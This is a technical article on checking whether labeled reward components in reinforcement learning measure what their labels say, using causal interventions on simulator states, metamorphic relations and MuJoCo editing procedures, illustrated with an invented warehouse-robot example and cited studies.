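# Testing whether reward component labels are faithful by editing simulator states

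## Labeled reward components and what makes a label faithful

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by scoring what it does. At each step the agent is in some state s (for a robot, its position, its speed, and what it is touching) and takes an action a. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The reward function R(s,a) gives the score for taking action a in state s. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

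In control tasks, the reward is often a sum of terms called reward components. A warehouse robot, for example, may lose points for hitting a shelf and for drawing power, and gain points for getting closer to its destination. The name that the designer gives each component ("collision", "energy", "progress") is its label. The label names the property of the simulated world that the component is supposed to measure, which is called the component's factor. If a person wrote the component as a line of code, anyone can check the label by reading the line. When a neural network computes the component, the label is a hypothesis that has to be tested by changing one factor in a simulated state, keeping the rest the same, and observing every component. No published study appears to have run this experiment in full on labeled components in a control task, so much of the evidence on how such labels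 fail comes from related cases, such as learned rewards that have no separate components.

### The additive form and its uses

With c running over the labels, the reward is

R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a).

The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Because the reward is a sum of components and expectations add, the Q-function is also a sum, Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a), with one value function Q_c for each component.

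van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used the split to speed up learning. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man they gave every pellet, ghost and fruit its own reward component and learned a separate value function for each. Their agent scored 25,304 points from the game's fixed start, against a human reference score of 15,693. They recommended choosing components so that only a few state variables mainly affect each one, since a function of few variables is easier to learn. A faithful label needs something similar, for a different reason.

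In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues then proposed, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explaining an agent's choice by comparing two actions component by component. Their reward difference explanation is the list of differences Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂), one per label. When the list is long, a "minimal sufficient explanation" shortens it to the smallest set of a₁'s advantages that outweighs the total of its disadvantages. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, applied the comparison to a robot arm that had to pick up cubes in a set order of colors. In one scene the arm chose a blue cube over a red one. The blue cube's value was 0.557 on color and 0.516 on shape; the red cube's was 0.017 and 0.745. The blue cube's advantage of 0.54 on color outweighed its disadvantage of 0.23 on shape.

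The same comparisons help with debugging. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that almost every decision was governed by terms the designers had added as hints, for low velocity and closeness to the pad, while the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each component a weight, so that R = Σ_c w_c R_c. A designer can then change a component's weight without changing what each component's value function has to predict. Their two-legged walker tended to stand still early in training because the penalty for falling outweighed the reward for moving. It walked sooner when they gradually raised the weight on the falling penalty from 0.01 to 1. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six later works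 that combine reward decomposition with other ways of explaining an agent.

All of these uses assume that the labels are accurate. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed people bar charts of component values for agents with different priorities, and the charts helped people work out each agent's priorities. They say decomposition faithfully represents the agent's decision model, which is true in the sense that the agent chooses actions using the values shown in the bars. A bar marked "speeding up" might still not track speeding up, but they could safely assume it did because the rewards in their studies came from code.

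A test of labels should also look at the reward components R_c before the values Q_c. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that values can mislead even when every reward component is correct. The method of van Seijen and colleagues updates each component's value function as if the agent would then act only to maximize that component. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its "gold" values counted gold it could still collect if the episode continued, and taking the treasure would have ended the episode. Updating every component using the action the whole agent would take fixes this problem. Even then, a value depends on the policy as well as the reward, so values are a poor way to find a mislabeled component.

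### Components in code and components in a network

Hand-coded labels can be wrong too. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page documents a simulated walking robot whose reward has four terms: a "healthy" bonus for staying upright, a reward for forward speed, a control cost of 0.1 times the squared size of the action, and a cost for contact forces. In version 4, a bug kept the contact cost at zero whatever the robot hit. Before version 5, the robot also received the healthy bonus on every step, even when it counted as unhealthy. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, which announces the fixes, reports a third error in the same family of simulations, where the logged entry for control cost sometimes held the contact cost instead. Hundreds of papers have used these environments, so such errors can last a long time. But reading the code is enough to confirm them, and changing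 a few lines fixes them.

A neural network has no line of code that defines each reward component. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (2025) describes a driving planner that scores each candidate path with predicted rewards, including "no collisions", "drivable area compliance", "time-to-collision", "comfort" and "ego progress". A simulator defines these criteria, and the network learns to predict them from a bird's-eye view of the scene. The network's "no collisions" output is a function learned by matching the simulator's coded collision check on the training examples, and it may not match that check in other scenes.

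There is even less reason to trust the labels if training matches only the total reward. Adding any function h(s,a) to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the sum, and therefore the training error, unchanged. As van Seijen and colleagues note, a reward function has infinitely many decompositions. Supervising each component separately removes this ambiguity only on the states in the training data.

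### Two conditions, and a warehouse robot

To say that a label is wrong, a tester first has to say what right would be. A reference function is the tester's written statement of how a component should respond to the state. A label is faithful if its component meets two conditions:

1. It responds to its own factor as the reference function says.
2. It does not respond directly to the factors that other labels name.

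The word "directly" allows for causes inside the simulated world. For example, a robot that is pushing against a shelf may draw more power, and its energy cost should then go up. Neither condition concerns whether the reward is good, so a collision component can be faithful even if the designer has set its penalty far too low.

The numbers in the warehouse robot example are invented. The robot's state includes contact C (1 if the robot is touching an obstacle, 0 if not), motor power P, progress g and speed v, which does not appear in any label.

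| Label | Factor | Reference function | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision | contact C | −10C | −10C·min(v,1) |
| energy | motor power P | −0.5P | −0.5P − 2C |
| progress | progress g | g | g |

The tester can feed states to the learned components and read their outputs, but cannot see the formulas in the last column. The training data explain how the faults arose. Every training collision happened at a speed of 1 or more, where min(v,1) equals 1 and the extra term has no effect. Contact also usually came with high power, so the energy component could include a penalty for contact with little loss of accuracy.

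"Collision" breaks the first condition because a contact at a speed of 0.1 subtracts 1 point, while the reference function subtracts 10. "Energy" meets the first condition, since each unit of power subtracts half a point, but breaks the second because it also includes a 2-point penalty for contact. "Progress" is faithful, so it can be used to check a test procedure for false positives.

Some of this is hard to see in the total reward. A contact at full speed reduces the total by 12 points, close enough to 10 that few people would investigate. A contact at a speed of 0.1 reduces it by 3, which matters if training produces a policy that nudges its way slowly past the shelves. A designer who triples the energy weight to save battery also adds 4 points to the penalty for every contact, which the designer could not predict from the labels.

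### Observing and intervening

The obvious check on the energy component, comparing its average outputs in logged states, does not show how much of a difference is due to power. Suppose that power averages 8 in the states with contact and 4 in the others. The energy output then averages −6 with contact and −2 without. Some of that gap is proper, since power was higher in the states with contact.

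A tester with an exact reference function can also subtract −0.5P from every output, which leaves −2 in the contact states and 0 elsewhere. But most of those contact states are also high-power states, so a component that ignored contact and penalized high power too heavily would leave nearly the same remainder. Enough logged contacts at low power would distinguish the two explanations, but the training data has few.

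In a structural causal model, an equation determines each variable's value from its causes. Intervening on a variable X means replacing its equation with a fixed value x, written do(X = x) in standard notation. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that this is fundamentally different from conditioning, which means selecting the cases in which X happened to equal x. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) uses the classic example of a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who switches it on learns nothing about the weather. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between observing sailors who happened to eat fruit and requiring a whole crew to eat it.

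State interventions are easy to run in a simulator. The tester copies a recorded state, called the base state, and sets one variable in the copy to a chosen value while holding stated others fixed. For the robot, let the base state have P = 4 and C = 0, so that the energy output is −2. Setting C to 1 and keeping P at 4 changes the output to −4. Under the reference function, the output should not change, and high power cannot explain the drop because power stayed the same.

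Lu and colleagues' robot arm experiment shows how little one can conclude without editing the simulator state. The shape component was meant to distinguish cubes from bowls. All three candidate objects in the scene were cubes, but the component's values were 0.426 and 0.516 for the two blue cubes and 0.745 for the red one. Color may have leaked into the shape component. But the cubes presumably also lay in different places, and position could affect these values because they include expected future reward. Recoloring one cube without moving it would be a far better test.

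### What held-out error leaves open

Developers normally judge a learned component by its error on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. For the robot's collision component, this error is exactly zero because the learned function differs from the reference function only for contacts at speeds below 1, and neither the training data nor the held-out data contains any. No amount of data from that source would change the result.

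The energy fault has a small effect on the average error. If one state in a hundred involves contact, an error of 2 points in those states gives a mean squared error of 0.04, which a developer would probably attribute to ordinary imprecision.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. It shows with examples from medical imaging, language processing and other fields that such predictors can behave very differently once in use. One may rely on the intended factor and another on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the factor in the training data but is not part of it.

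*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind in simulated robot manipulation. The learned rewards have no labeled components, but the question is still which feature the network uses. Each scene had a large cube and a small one, one red and one blue, and the task was to pick, push, place or pull the larger. The network learned from pairs of trajectories to give a higher score to the one that handled the larger cube. Within each task the larger cube always had the same color, so size and color explained the training data equally well. The researchers then measured how often the reward ranked new pairs correctly, first with the familiar colors and then with the colors swapped.

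With camera images as input, the reward for pulling ranked every held-out pair correctly. After the swap it ranked only 5.3% correctly, where guessing would give 50%, so it was almost always following color. The reward for pushing also had a perfect held-out score, but it still ranked 61% correctly after the swap. When the networks received state variables instead, pushing fell only from 100% to 98.7%, while picking fell from 98% to 54%. The training data had the same flaw in all these cases, and the held-out scores did not show which rewards had learned it.

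## Writing down what each component should respond to

The color swap worked as a test because Hwang and colleagues knew beforehand what the reward ought to do, which was to follow size and ignore color. A label such as "collision" needs a similar statement before anyone edits a state. For each component, the tester writes down which simulator variables make up the factor, whether the output should rise or fall with them, by how much and over what range, and which changes should have no effect. For the warehouse robot, with invented ranges, the specification could be:

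| Label | Variable and range | Prescribed response | Changes that should have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision | contact C, 0 or 1 | falls by 10 when C goes from 0 to 1 | speed, power or progress, at fixed C |
| energy | motor power P, 0 to 12 | falls by 0.5 per unit of P | contact, speed or progress, at fixed P |
| progress | progress g, −1 to 1 | rises by 1 per unit of g | contact, speed or power, at fixed g |

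The expected size of a response and the range over which it holds need as much care as its sign. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page gives the reward formulas for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's control cost, like the humanoid's, grows with the squared size of the action, so doubling every motor command should quadruple it. The contact cost clips each contact force to between −1 and 1 before squaring it. Raising a force from 0.5 to 1 should therefore quadruple its contribution, while raising it from 2 to 20 should change nothing. A tester who expected harder impacts always to raise the contact cost would wrongly report a fault.

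### What a label could mean

Many labels are too vague to specify in this way. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that designers of driving rewards penalize collisions in several ways. The simplest is a fixed penalty whenever the car hits something. Other designs scale the penalty by the damage, by what the car hit, or by its speed v, as in −x(v² + 0.5), where x sets the size of the penalty. Others act before any contact. They penalize closeness to an obstacle, or a short time to collision, which is the time left before impact if everything keeps moving as it is. Each meaning leads to a different test:

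| Meaning of "collision" | An edit that should change the output | An edit that should not |
|---|---|---|
| contact | put the robot against a shelf | change its speed during contact |
| impact | make the same contact harder | move a shelf that the robot is not touching |
| closeness | move a shelf from 2 m away to 0.5 m | change the robot's speed at a fixed distance |
| predicted risk | raise the robot's speed toward the shelf | change the motor power at a fixed speed and distance |

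Suppose the warehouse robot is 1 m from a shelf and the tester raises its speed toward the shelf from 0.5 to 1 m/s. The time to collision falls from 2 seconds to 1. A risk component that penalizes times below, say, 1.5 seconds should respond, but components for contact, impact or closeness should not.

The same behavior can also be wrong under one meaning of a label and correct under another. The robot's learned collision component, −10C·min(v,1), depends on speed, which is wrong if "collision" means contact. If "collision" means impact, the component should depend on speed, but the form of that dependence still has to be checked. At a speed of zero, the formula above gives half of x, while the learned component gives zero.

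A specification has to define which objects count and what counts as hitting them, because a simulator's own definitions may not match what the tester means. In the driving simulator openPASS, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *EventDetector* page, two objects have collided if their two-dimensional bounding boxes intersect. Two cars with rounded corners could meet that condition without touching. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the driving simulator CARLA registers an event when a vehicle hits something and stores the impulse of the impact as a separate part of the event. In Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, the vase in one version of a navigation task activates no cost, but vases in a harder version activate constraints on contact and velocity.

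"Energy" is also ambiguous. *Ant* measures it by the size of the motor commands. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) uses the sum of absolute joint torques, and also tries mechanical power, which is torque times rotation speed. It warns that mechanical power can understate the current drawn from the battery when torque is high and motion is low. A robot pushing against a shelf is in that situation. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) has a reward term called "electrical energy" that estimates wheel power from the commanded speed, and notes that this misses the current drawn by a stalled wheel. In the warehouse example, P means the electrical power that the motors actually draw.

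Abouelazm and colleagues found that many designs measure "progress" by distance traveled or speed, so a car can earn progress reward while driving away from its destination. A simple test is to turn the car around and keep its speed the same. The component's output should change sign if progress means distance gained along the route, and stay the same if it means speed.

### Offsets and units

The tester also has to decide what the zero point and the units are. Training on the total alone can leave constants in the components, such as an extra 3 points in energy that collision cancels. The energy component is then −0.5P + 3. At P = 4 its output is 1, while the reference function gives −2, and comparing single outputs would show an error of 3 in every state. Comparing an edited state with its base state removes the constant, whatever its value k:

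(−0.5P′ + k) − (−0.5P + k) = −0.5(P′ − P).

Such constants can have physical causes. *Current as Touch* (2026), which uses motor current to sense contact in robot hands, notes that the measured current includes an offset from electronics, calibration and static load. A component trained to reproduce a cost based on raw current could include that offset and still respond correctly to changes in current.

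Differences remove constants, so they cannot show whether a constant is harmful. A fixed penalty on every step can matter a great deal. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car blocked by an obstacle that can score better by crashing than by waiting, because the penalties for lack of progress eventually add up to more than the collision penalty. If the constant matters for the task, the specification should give the intended zero point, and the tester should check it separately.

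Taking differences does not correct the units either. The Farama Foundation reports that some of its simulated robot environments used to log the control cost without multiplying it by its weight. With a weight of 0.1, a network trained on those logged values would learn a response ten times as large as that of the term in the actual reward. Changing the time step can cause a similar mismatch, since halving it halves the energy used per step but leaves the power unchanged.

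### Missing and overlapping labels

Even if each row of a specification is clear, the rows may not fit together. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on driving, ten of them in detail. Failing any of four checks means that the reward has a problem:

- it contains unsafe hints about how to behave;
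- it ranks two drives differently from people;
- it accepts too much risk;
- it encourages a loophole that a policy can learn.

The other four are warnings about missing attributes, redundant attributes, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete task descriptions. "Attributes" here are the quantities the reward adds up, so they correspond to components.

The check for redundant attributes is the most useful for labels. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalize damage to the car, but only the collision penalty covers harm to other people, and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects, and repair costs, then deleting the repair part because the repair penalty already covers it. Without a decision about which penalty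 covers damage to the car, a tester who sees the repair penalty respond to a dent cannot tell whether the response is a fault.

The reward does not respond to an attribute that no component measures. For example, if no component measures passenger comfort, a policy may brake and accelerate hard to make progress. Testing the existing labels will not reveal the missing component, since all of them can be faithful.

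The check for hints, or reward shaping, is whether a component measures an outcome or encourages a way of achieving it. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, including rewards for staying near the center of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes is faithful to the label "lane change" but not to the label "safety", because it also penalizes a car that changes lanes to keep away from a pedestrian.

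Comparing whole drives reveals less about individual components. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine reward functions, and seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashed halfway than to a car that stayed parked. This could happen because the collision penalty is too small or the progress reward too large, even if every label is accurate.

Their method for finding loopholes is closer to a test by editing. The designer takes a drive with undesirable behavior, changes it as little as possible to remove that behavior, and compares the two drives' total rewards. If the worse drive scores higher, there is probably a loophole. Recording every component for both drives would also show where the extra points came from. Knox and colleagues suggest that their checks could also partly evaluate learned rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues found no other comprehensive framework for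 validating driving rewards, and point out that checking for loopholes by hand is impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

### When one factor causes another

Collision and repair costs overlap by definition. Contact and power are separate quantities, but contact affects power. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) uses this effect to detect collisions. It predicts the motor current a robot arm should draw if nothing is touching it, and treats a large enough departure from the prediction as a sign of contact.

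Suppose that touching a shelf raises the warehouse robot's power from 2 to 4, because its wheels keep pushing. The energy component then gives:

| State | Reference, −0.5P | Learned, −0.5P − 2C |
|---|---|---|
| no contact, P = 2 | −1 | −1 |
| contact, P kept at 2 | −1 | −3 |
| contact, P rises to 4 | −2 | −4 |

The total effect of contact is the change in output when the tester introduces contact and lets its consequences follow. It is −1 for the reference component and −3 for the learned one. The direct effect is the change when the tester introduces contact and holds the other variables fixed. It is 0 for the reference component and −2 for the learned one. Writing R(C,P) for the energy output, with P₀ and P₁ for the power before and after contact, the two effects are:

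- total effect = R(1,P₁) − R(0,P₀)
- direct effect at power p = R(1,p) − R(0,p)

The second condition for a faithful label concerns the direct effect because even the reference component has a total effect of −1. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, makes the same distinction for hiring discrimination. A court asks whether the employer would have made the same decision if the person had been of a different race and everything else, including qualifications, had been the same. Here, contact corresponds to race and power corresponds to qualifications.

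Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of a model's prediction should credit a feature that affects the prediction only through other features. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, consider a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature and ignores the season. They argue that an explanation should give the season some credit because it influences the temperature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the model's inputs from the real-world features they represent. In that case, changing the season input doesn't change the temperature input, so the season gets no credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate.

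Whether "energy" is an accurate name depends on the function the network computes, so the approach of Janzing and colleagues fits that question. But a designer who wants to know how much a bump lowers the robot's overall reward needs the total effect, summed over all the components. At full speed, that effect is −13 for the learned reward and −11 for the reference.

The direct effect can depend on the values at which the tester holds the other variables. Suppose the energy component applied its 2-point contact penalty only when power was above 3. Contact would have a direct effect of −2 with power held at 4, but none with power held at 2, where the component would look faithful. Pearl calls the effect at a level the experimenter chooses the controlled direct effect. The natural direct effect holds power at its value before the change, which is 2 here, so it would be zero despite the fault.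 By Pearl's definition, a variable has a controlled direct effect if changing it changes the output at even one setting of the other variables. Contact must have no such effect on a faithful energy component at any setting in the specified range, so the tester should try several, including the power levels that contact actually produces.

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that this can happen even if the edited factor does not influence the variable held fixed. It therefore advises against defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. In the threshold example, the total effect is −3, so the subtraction would give −3 with power held at 2 and −1 with power held at 4.

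To measure the direct effect, the tester must change contact without changing power. This is easy if the two are separate inputs to the network. It is harder if the network takes camera images as input, because power may not be visible in them. If it isn't, the component can only estimate power from things like contact, so it may be unable to satisfy the specification. The simulator's physics may also never produce firm contact at unchanged power.

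Measuring the total effect requires a simulator that can run forward after contact begins. The tester also has to specify what the robot does next and when to measure power, since power may take a few steps to rise. A correct total effect does not show that a component is faithful. Suppose the learned component were −0.25P − 0.5C. Contact would lower it from −0.5 to −1.5, and this change of −1 would match the reference, even though the component gives power half the correct weight and also penalizes contact directly.

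### Relations in place of an exact reference

A tester often cannot say what a component should output in a given state, such as how many points it should subtract for a hard bump against a cardboard box. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing deals with it by checking how outputs change between related inputs. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a program that computes factorials. Someone who does not know 20! or 21! can still check that the program's answer for 21 is 21 times its answer for 20.

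Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define a metamorphic relation for a function f: X → Y as a relation over two or more inputs and their outputs, R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ with n ≥ 2, that must hold if f is correct. For two inputs, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, write it as an implication:

for all x and y, r_in(x,y) ⇒ r_out(f(x), f(y)).

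For a reward component, f is R_c, x is the base state and y is the edited state. The condition r_in says how the two states differ, and r_out says how the outputs must then compare. For example, if s has no contact, s′ has contact, and all other variables are equal, then R_energy(s′) = R_energy(s). Here are three relations for "collision", in the sense of contact, and two for "energy":

| Label | Change from the base state, all else fixed | Required outcome | Learned component |
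|---|---|---|---|
| collision | contact begins | output falls | holds at any speed above zero |
| collision | speed changes during contact | no change | fails: −10 at speed 1, −1 at speed 0.1 |
| collision | motor power changes | no change | holds |
| energy | motor power rises | output falls | holds |
| energy | contact begins | no change | fails: output falls by 2 |

These relations find both faults without using the numbers 10 and 0.5 from the reference functions, but they can miss others. Gross and colleagues stress that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and that many relations are too weak to reveal much. For example, a collision component of −0.001C would satisfy all three relations for "collision". If the tester knows that a contact should lower the component by at least 8 points, adding that requirement to the first relation would catch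 the error.

Writing relations takes knowledge of the task. Tappler and colleagues say people generally have to create them by hand, for example from symmetries in the environment. Their relations and those of Gross and colleagues apply to policies, not reward components. In one example from Gross and colleagues, a spacecraft landing under stronger gravity should use more thrust.

In *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) show how to avoid false alarms in such tests. They tested neural networks that predict solutions to problems such as running a power grid at the lowest cost. Renumbering a grid's connection points should only renumber the answer, but on a standard 14-point grid it changed one prediction by about 30,000 times the threshold for a violation. Before counting a violation, they check that the relation applies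 to the case, solve both versions with a conventional solver to confirm that the answers should correspond, and check that the difference exceeds rounding error. For the warehouse robot, a tester can read contact and power from the simulator in both states to confirm that only the intended variable changed.

Nair and colleagues also found that untrained copies of their grid networks, with random weights, failed nearly the same relations. A violation therefore does not show that the training data caused the fault. Running the same relations on an untrained copy of a reward network would be an easy comparison.

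A violation does not show which of the two outputs is wrong. Nair and colleagues prove that if the correct answer is unique and two predictions that should agree differ by δ, at least one is wrong by δ/2 or more. The collision component's outputs at speeds of 1 and 0.1 differ by 9, so at least one is off by 4.5 or more. Comparing both outputs with the reference function shows that the whole error of 9 is at the lower speed, which the relation alone cannot show.

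## Editing the simulator state

A relation such as "contact begins, all else fixed" compares a base state with a copy in which only the contact differs. Most physics simulators have no contact variable for the tester to set, because they compute contact from the objects' positions and shapes. To put the warehouse robot in contact with a shelf, the tester has to move one of them and let the simulator detect the contact.

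If the reward network takes a short list of numbers as input, the tester could overwrite the entry for contact without changing the simulator state. This works if the list holds only contact, power, progress and speed. If it also holds the distance to the nearest shelf, the edited list could combine contact with a distance of half a meter, which never occurs in training. Edits to camera images have the same problem. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) distinguishes changing an image's pixels from changing the game state that the image shows. Blurring or masking pixels can produce an image that the game would never draw, and the network's output for it may not mean anything. If the state changes instead, the game draws the new image by its usual rules.

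### What can be set and what must be recomputed

MuJoCo is the physics simulator behind the Farama Foundation's ant and humanoid robots. MuJoCo's *Simulation* page lists the variables that determine everything else at a given moment, under the name "integration state". They include positions, velocities, the internal states of motors, the time, the control signals and any forces that the user applies. Contacts, contact forces and sensor readings are functions of these variables, so the tester has to change them indirectly. For the warehouse robot, the edits would be:

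| To change | In MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| the robot's position or speed | set it directly |
| a shelf's position | make the shelf a "mocap body", a fixed body whose position the user controls, and set that position |
| contact | move the robot or the shelf |
| motor power | change the control signal or the wheel speed |
| a box's mass | change it in the model, then update the constants that depend on it |
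| a box's size | change the model's description and compile it again |

The shelf needs special treatment because MuJoCo sets up collision detection on the assumption that ordinary fixed bodies don't move. Moving one during the simulation invalidates that setup.

After any of these edits, the simulator has to recompute the quantities that depend on the edited variable. MuJoCo's step function computes contacts and forces for the current state and then moves the state forward in time, so after each step the stored contacts are one time step old. The function mj_forward recomputes them without advancing time. The tester should call it on both the edited and unedited copies, because otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of a one-step delay.

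Some simulators have no such function. According to the *Known Issues* page for Isaac Sim, a robot simulator that uses the PhysX physics engine, a user who sets a robot's joints cannot update the positions of its linked parts without advancing the simulation, and camera images also stay out of date until the next step. A tester using Isaac Sim therefore has to advance both copies by one step before scoring them, so the result will already include the edit's first consequences.

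### Making and scoring an edited copy

The whole procedure has nine steps:

1. Save the base state. Besides the simulator's own variables, save whatever the surrounding program remembers, such as earlier camera frames, the last distance to the destination and the state of the random number generator.
2. Make two copies, one to edit and one to leave alone.
3. Set the chosen variable in the first copy.
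4. Recompute the positions of linked parts, the contacts and the sensor readings in both copies.
5. Read every factor from both copies and check that only the intended one differs.
6. If the network reads several recent images, rebuild the earlier ones to fit the edit.
7. Render the current image in both copies, with the same camera and lighting.
8. Score both copies with every component, after switching off any random parts of the network.
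9. Restore the base state and score it again. The outputs should match those of the unedited copy.

A sham edit, which goes through all these steps but changes no factor, shows whether the procedure itself alters the outputs.

A tester who plans to run the simulation forward should save more than one who only scores a state. Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state* page, for another robot simulator, describes a fast way to save and restore the changing variables, and a slower full copy that "steps on exactly as the original". The fast way should be enough for scoring, but running forward calls for the full copy. In MuJoCo, copying the integration state is enough for identical results. It includes the previous accelerations, which the solver uses as its starting guess. A different guess usually has a negligible effect at first, but in many systems such small differences grow exponentially.

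Suppose the warehouse robot is 1 cm from a shelf, with P = 4, v = 0.1 and g = 0.02. The tester moves the shelf 1 cm toward the robot, so that they just touch, and changes nothing else. The learned components then give:

| Component | Base state | Edited state | Change | Prescribed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collision | 0 | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| energy | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| progress | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

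This one edit reveals both faults only because the tester scored every component. Someone who checked only the collision output would have missed the contact penalty inside the energy component.

Power stays at 4 in the edited copy because MuJoCo computes the motor forces from the control signals and the current motion before it computes the contact forces. Power can only rise on later steps. Acceleration changes immediately because it depends on the contact forces. A comfort component that measures acceleration should therefore respond to this edit, and its response would not be a fault.

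### Faults that ruin an edit

An edit can go wrong without causing an error message. The common faults leave signs that the tester can look for:

| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two bodies overlap | contact forces far above those in recorded states; the bodies fly apart on the next step | move them until they just touch |
| A velocity no longer fits the position | a box that the tester placed on the floor bounces, because it still has the speed of its fall | set the velocity along with the position |
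| Contacts, sensor readings or images are out of date | the robot touches the shelf but the contact list is empty, or the image is the same as before the edit | recompute, and render again |
| Frames in the history contradict each other | an object's movement between frames does not match its speed | edit every frame, or go back and simulate again |
| The program stores the variable in two places | two readings of the same quantity disagree, or the edit disappears after one step | edit both |
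| The simulator has reset itself | the clock is back near zero and every body is in its starting position | make a smaller edit |

A reset is the easiest of these problems to miss. When a position, velocity or acceleration becomes invalid or too large, MuJoCo's step function restores the default state and continues. The tester may then score an ordinary state unrelated to the edit. mj_forward does not make this check, so a bad value can also go unnoticed until the next step.

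A single image does not show motion, so networks that read images often take several recent frames together. Suppose the frames are 0.05 seconds apart and the tester moves the robot half a meter in the latest frame only. The robot then appears to move at 10 m/s, while its actual speed is 0.1 m/s. A collision component that depends on speed could respond to the jump, and the tester would attribute the response to contact. Making the same half-meter shift in every frame preserves the apparent speed. The tester can also go back several steps, make the edit there and replay the recorded actions. This gives consistent images, but the robot may not end up in the intended position. Delayed sensors and motors raise the same issue in MuJoCo, which keeps a buffer of their earlier values.

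Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) describe a variable stored in two places in *Toybox*. They concluded from observation that the enemies in the maze game Amidar follow fixed loops, probably stored in a table. If an experimenter moves an enemy, it will "teleport" to the next position in the table one step later. A reward program can have the same problem if it calculates progress by storing the robot's last distance to its destination. If the tester moves the robot without updating that number, the robot will appear to have covered the whole distance of the move in one step.

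MuJoCo can also save time by putting motionless objects to "sleep", meaning it stops updating them. Most sensors on a sleeping object keep their last value from when it was awake, and the object can stay in mid-air. Switching this feature off before testing avoids both problems.

An edit can also work as intended and still change too much. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally alters other relevant parts of the system, and give the example of teleporting a player to a new position. Moving the warehouse robot to a shelf on the far side of the building changes its contact, but also its distance from the destination and everything its camera sees. Moving the shelf a centimeter changes much less.

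### When the reward reads a transition

Some components score a transition (s, a, s′), where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. For example, a progress component might measure g = d(s) − d(s′), where d is the distance left to the destination. If the robot goes from 10.00 m away to 9.98 m away, g is 0.02 m. If a tester then moves the robot 2 m closer in s but leaves s′ unchanged, the robot appears to go from 8.00 m away to 9.98 m away in one step, which no action could produce, and g becomes −1.98 m.

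There are three ways to edit a transition:

- Edit s, keep the action and let the simulator compute a new s′. The step obeys the simulated physics, but other variables in s′ may change as a result of the edit.
- Make the same edit in s and s′. The robot then goes from 8.00 m to 7.98 m, and progress stays at 0.02. This is only right if the robot would have moved the same way in the new place.
- Edit s′ alone. This isolates a factor that the component reads at the end of the step, such as contact after the action, but it may describe an impossible step.

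MuJoCo has a tool for checking the last two. It calculates the force needed to produce an object's motion. Any force that the simulated motors and contacts do not account for is a measure of how far the step departs from physics.

Evidence that impossible steps matter comes from work on whole learned rewards without labeled components. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) examines EPIC, an earlier measure of the distance between two reward functions. EPIC scores transitions between arbitrary pairs of states, including impossible ones, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. The paper proposes another measure, DARD, which takes each next state from a model of the environment so that the transitions are at least close to possible.

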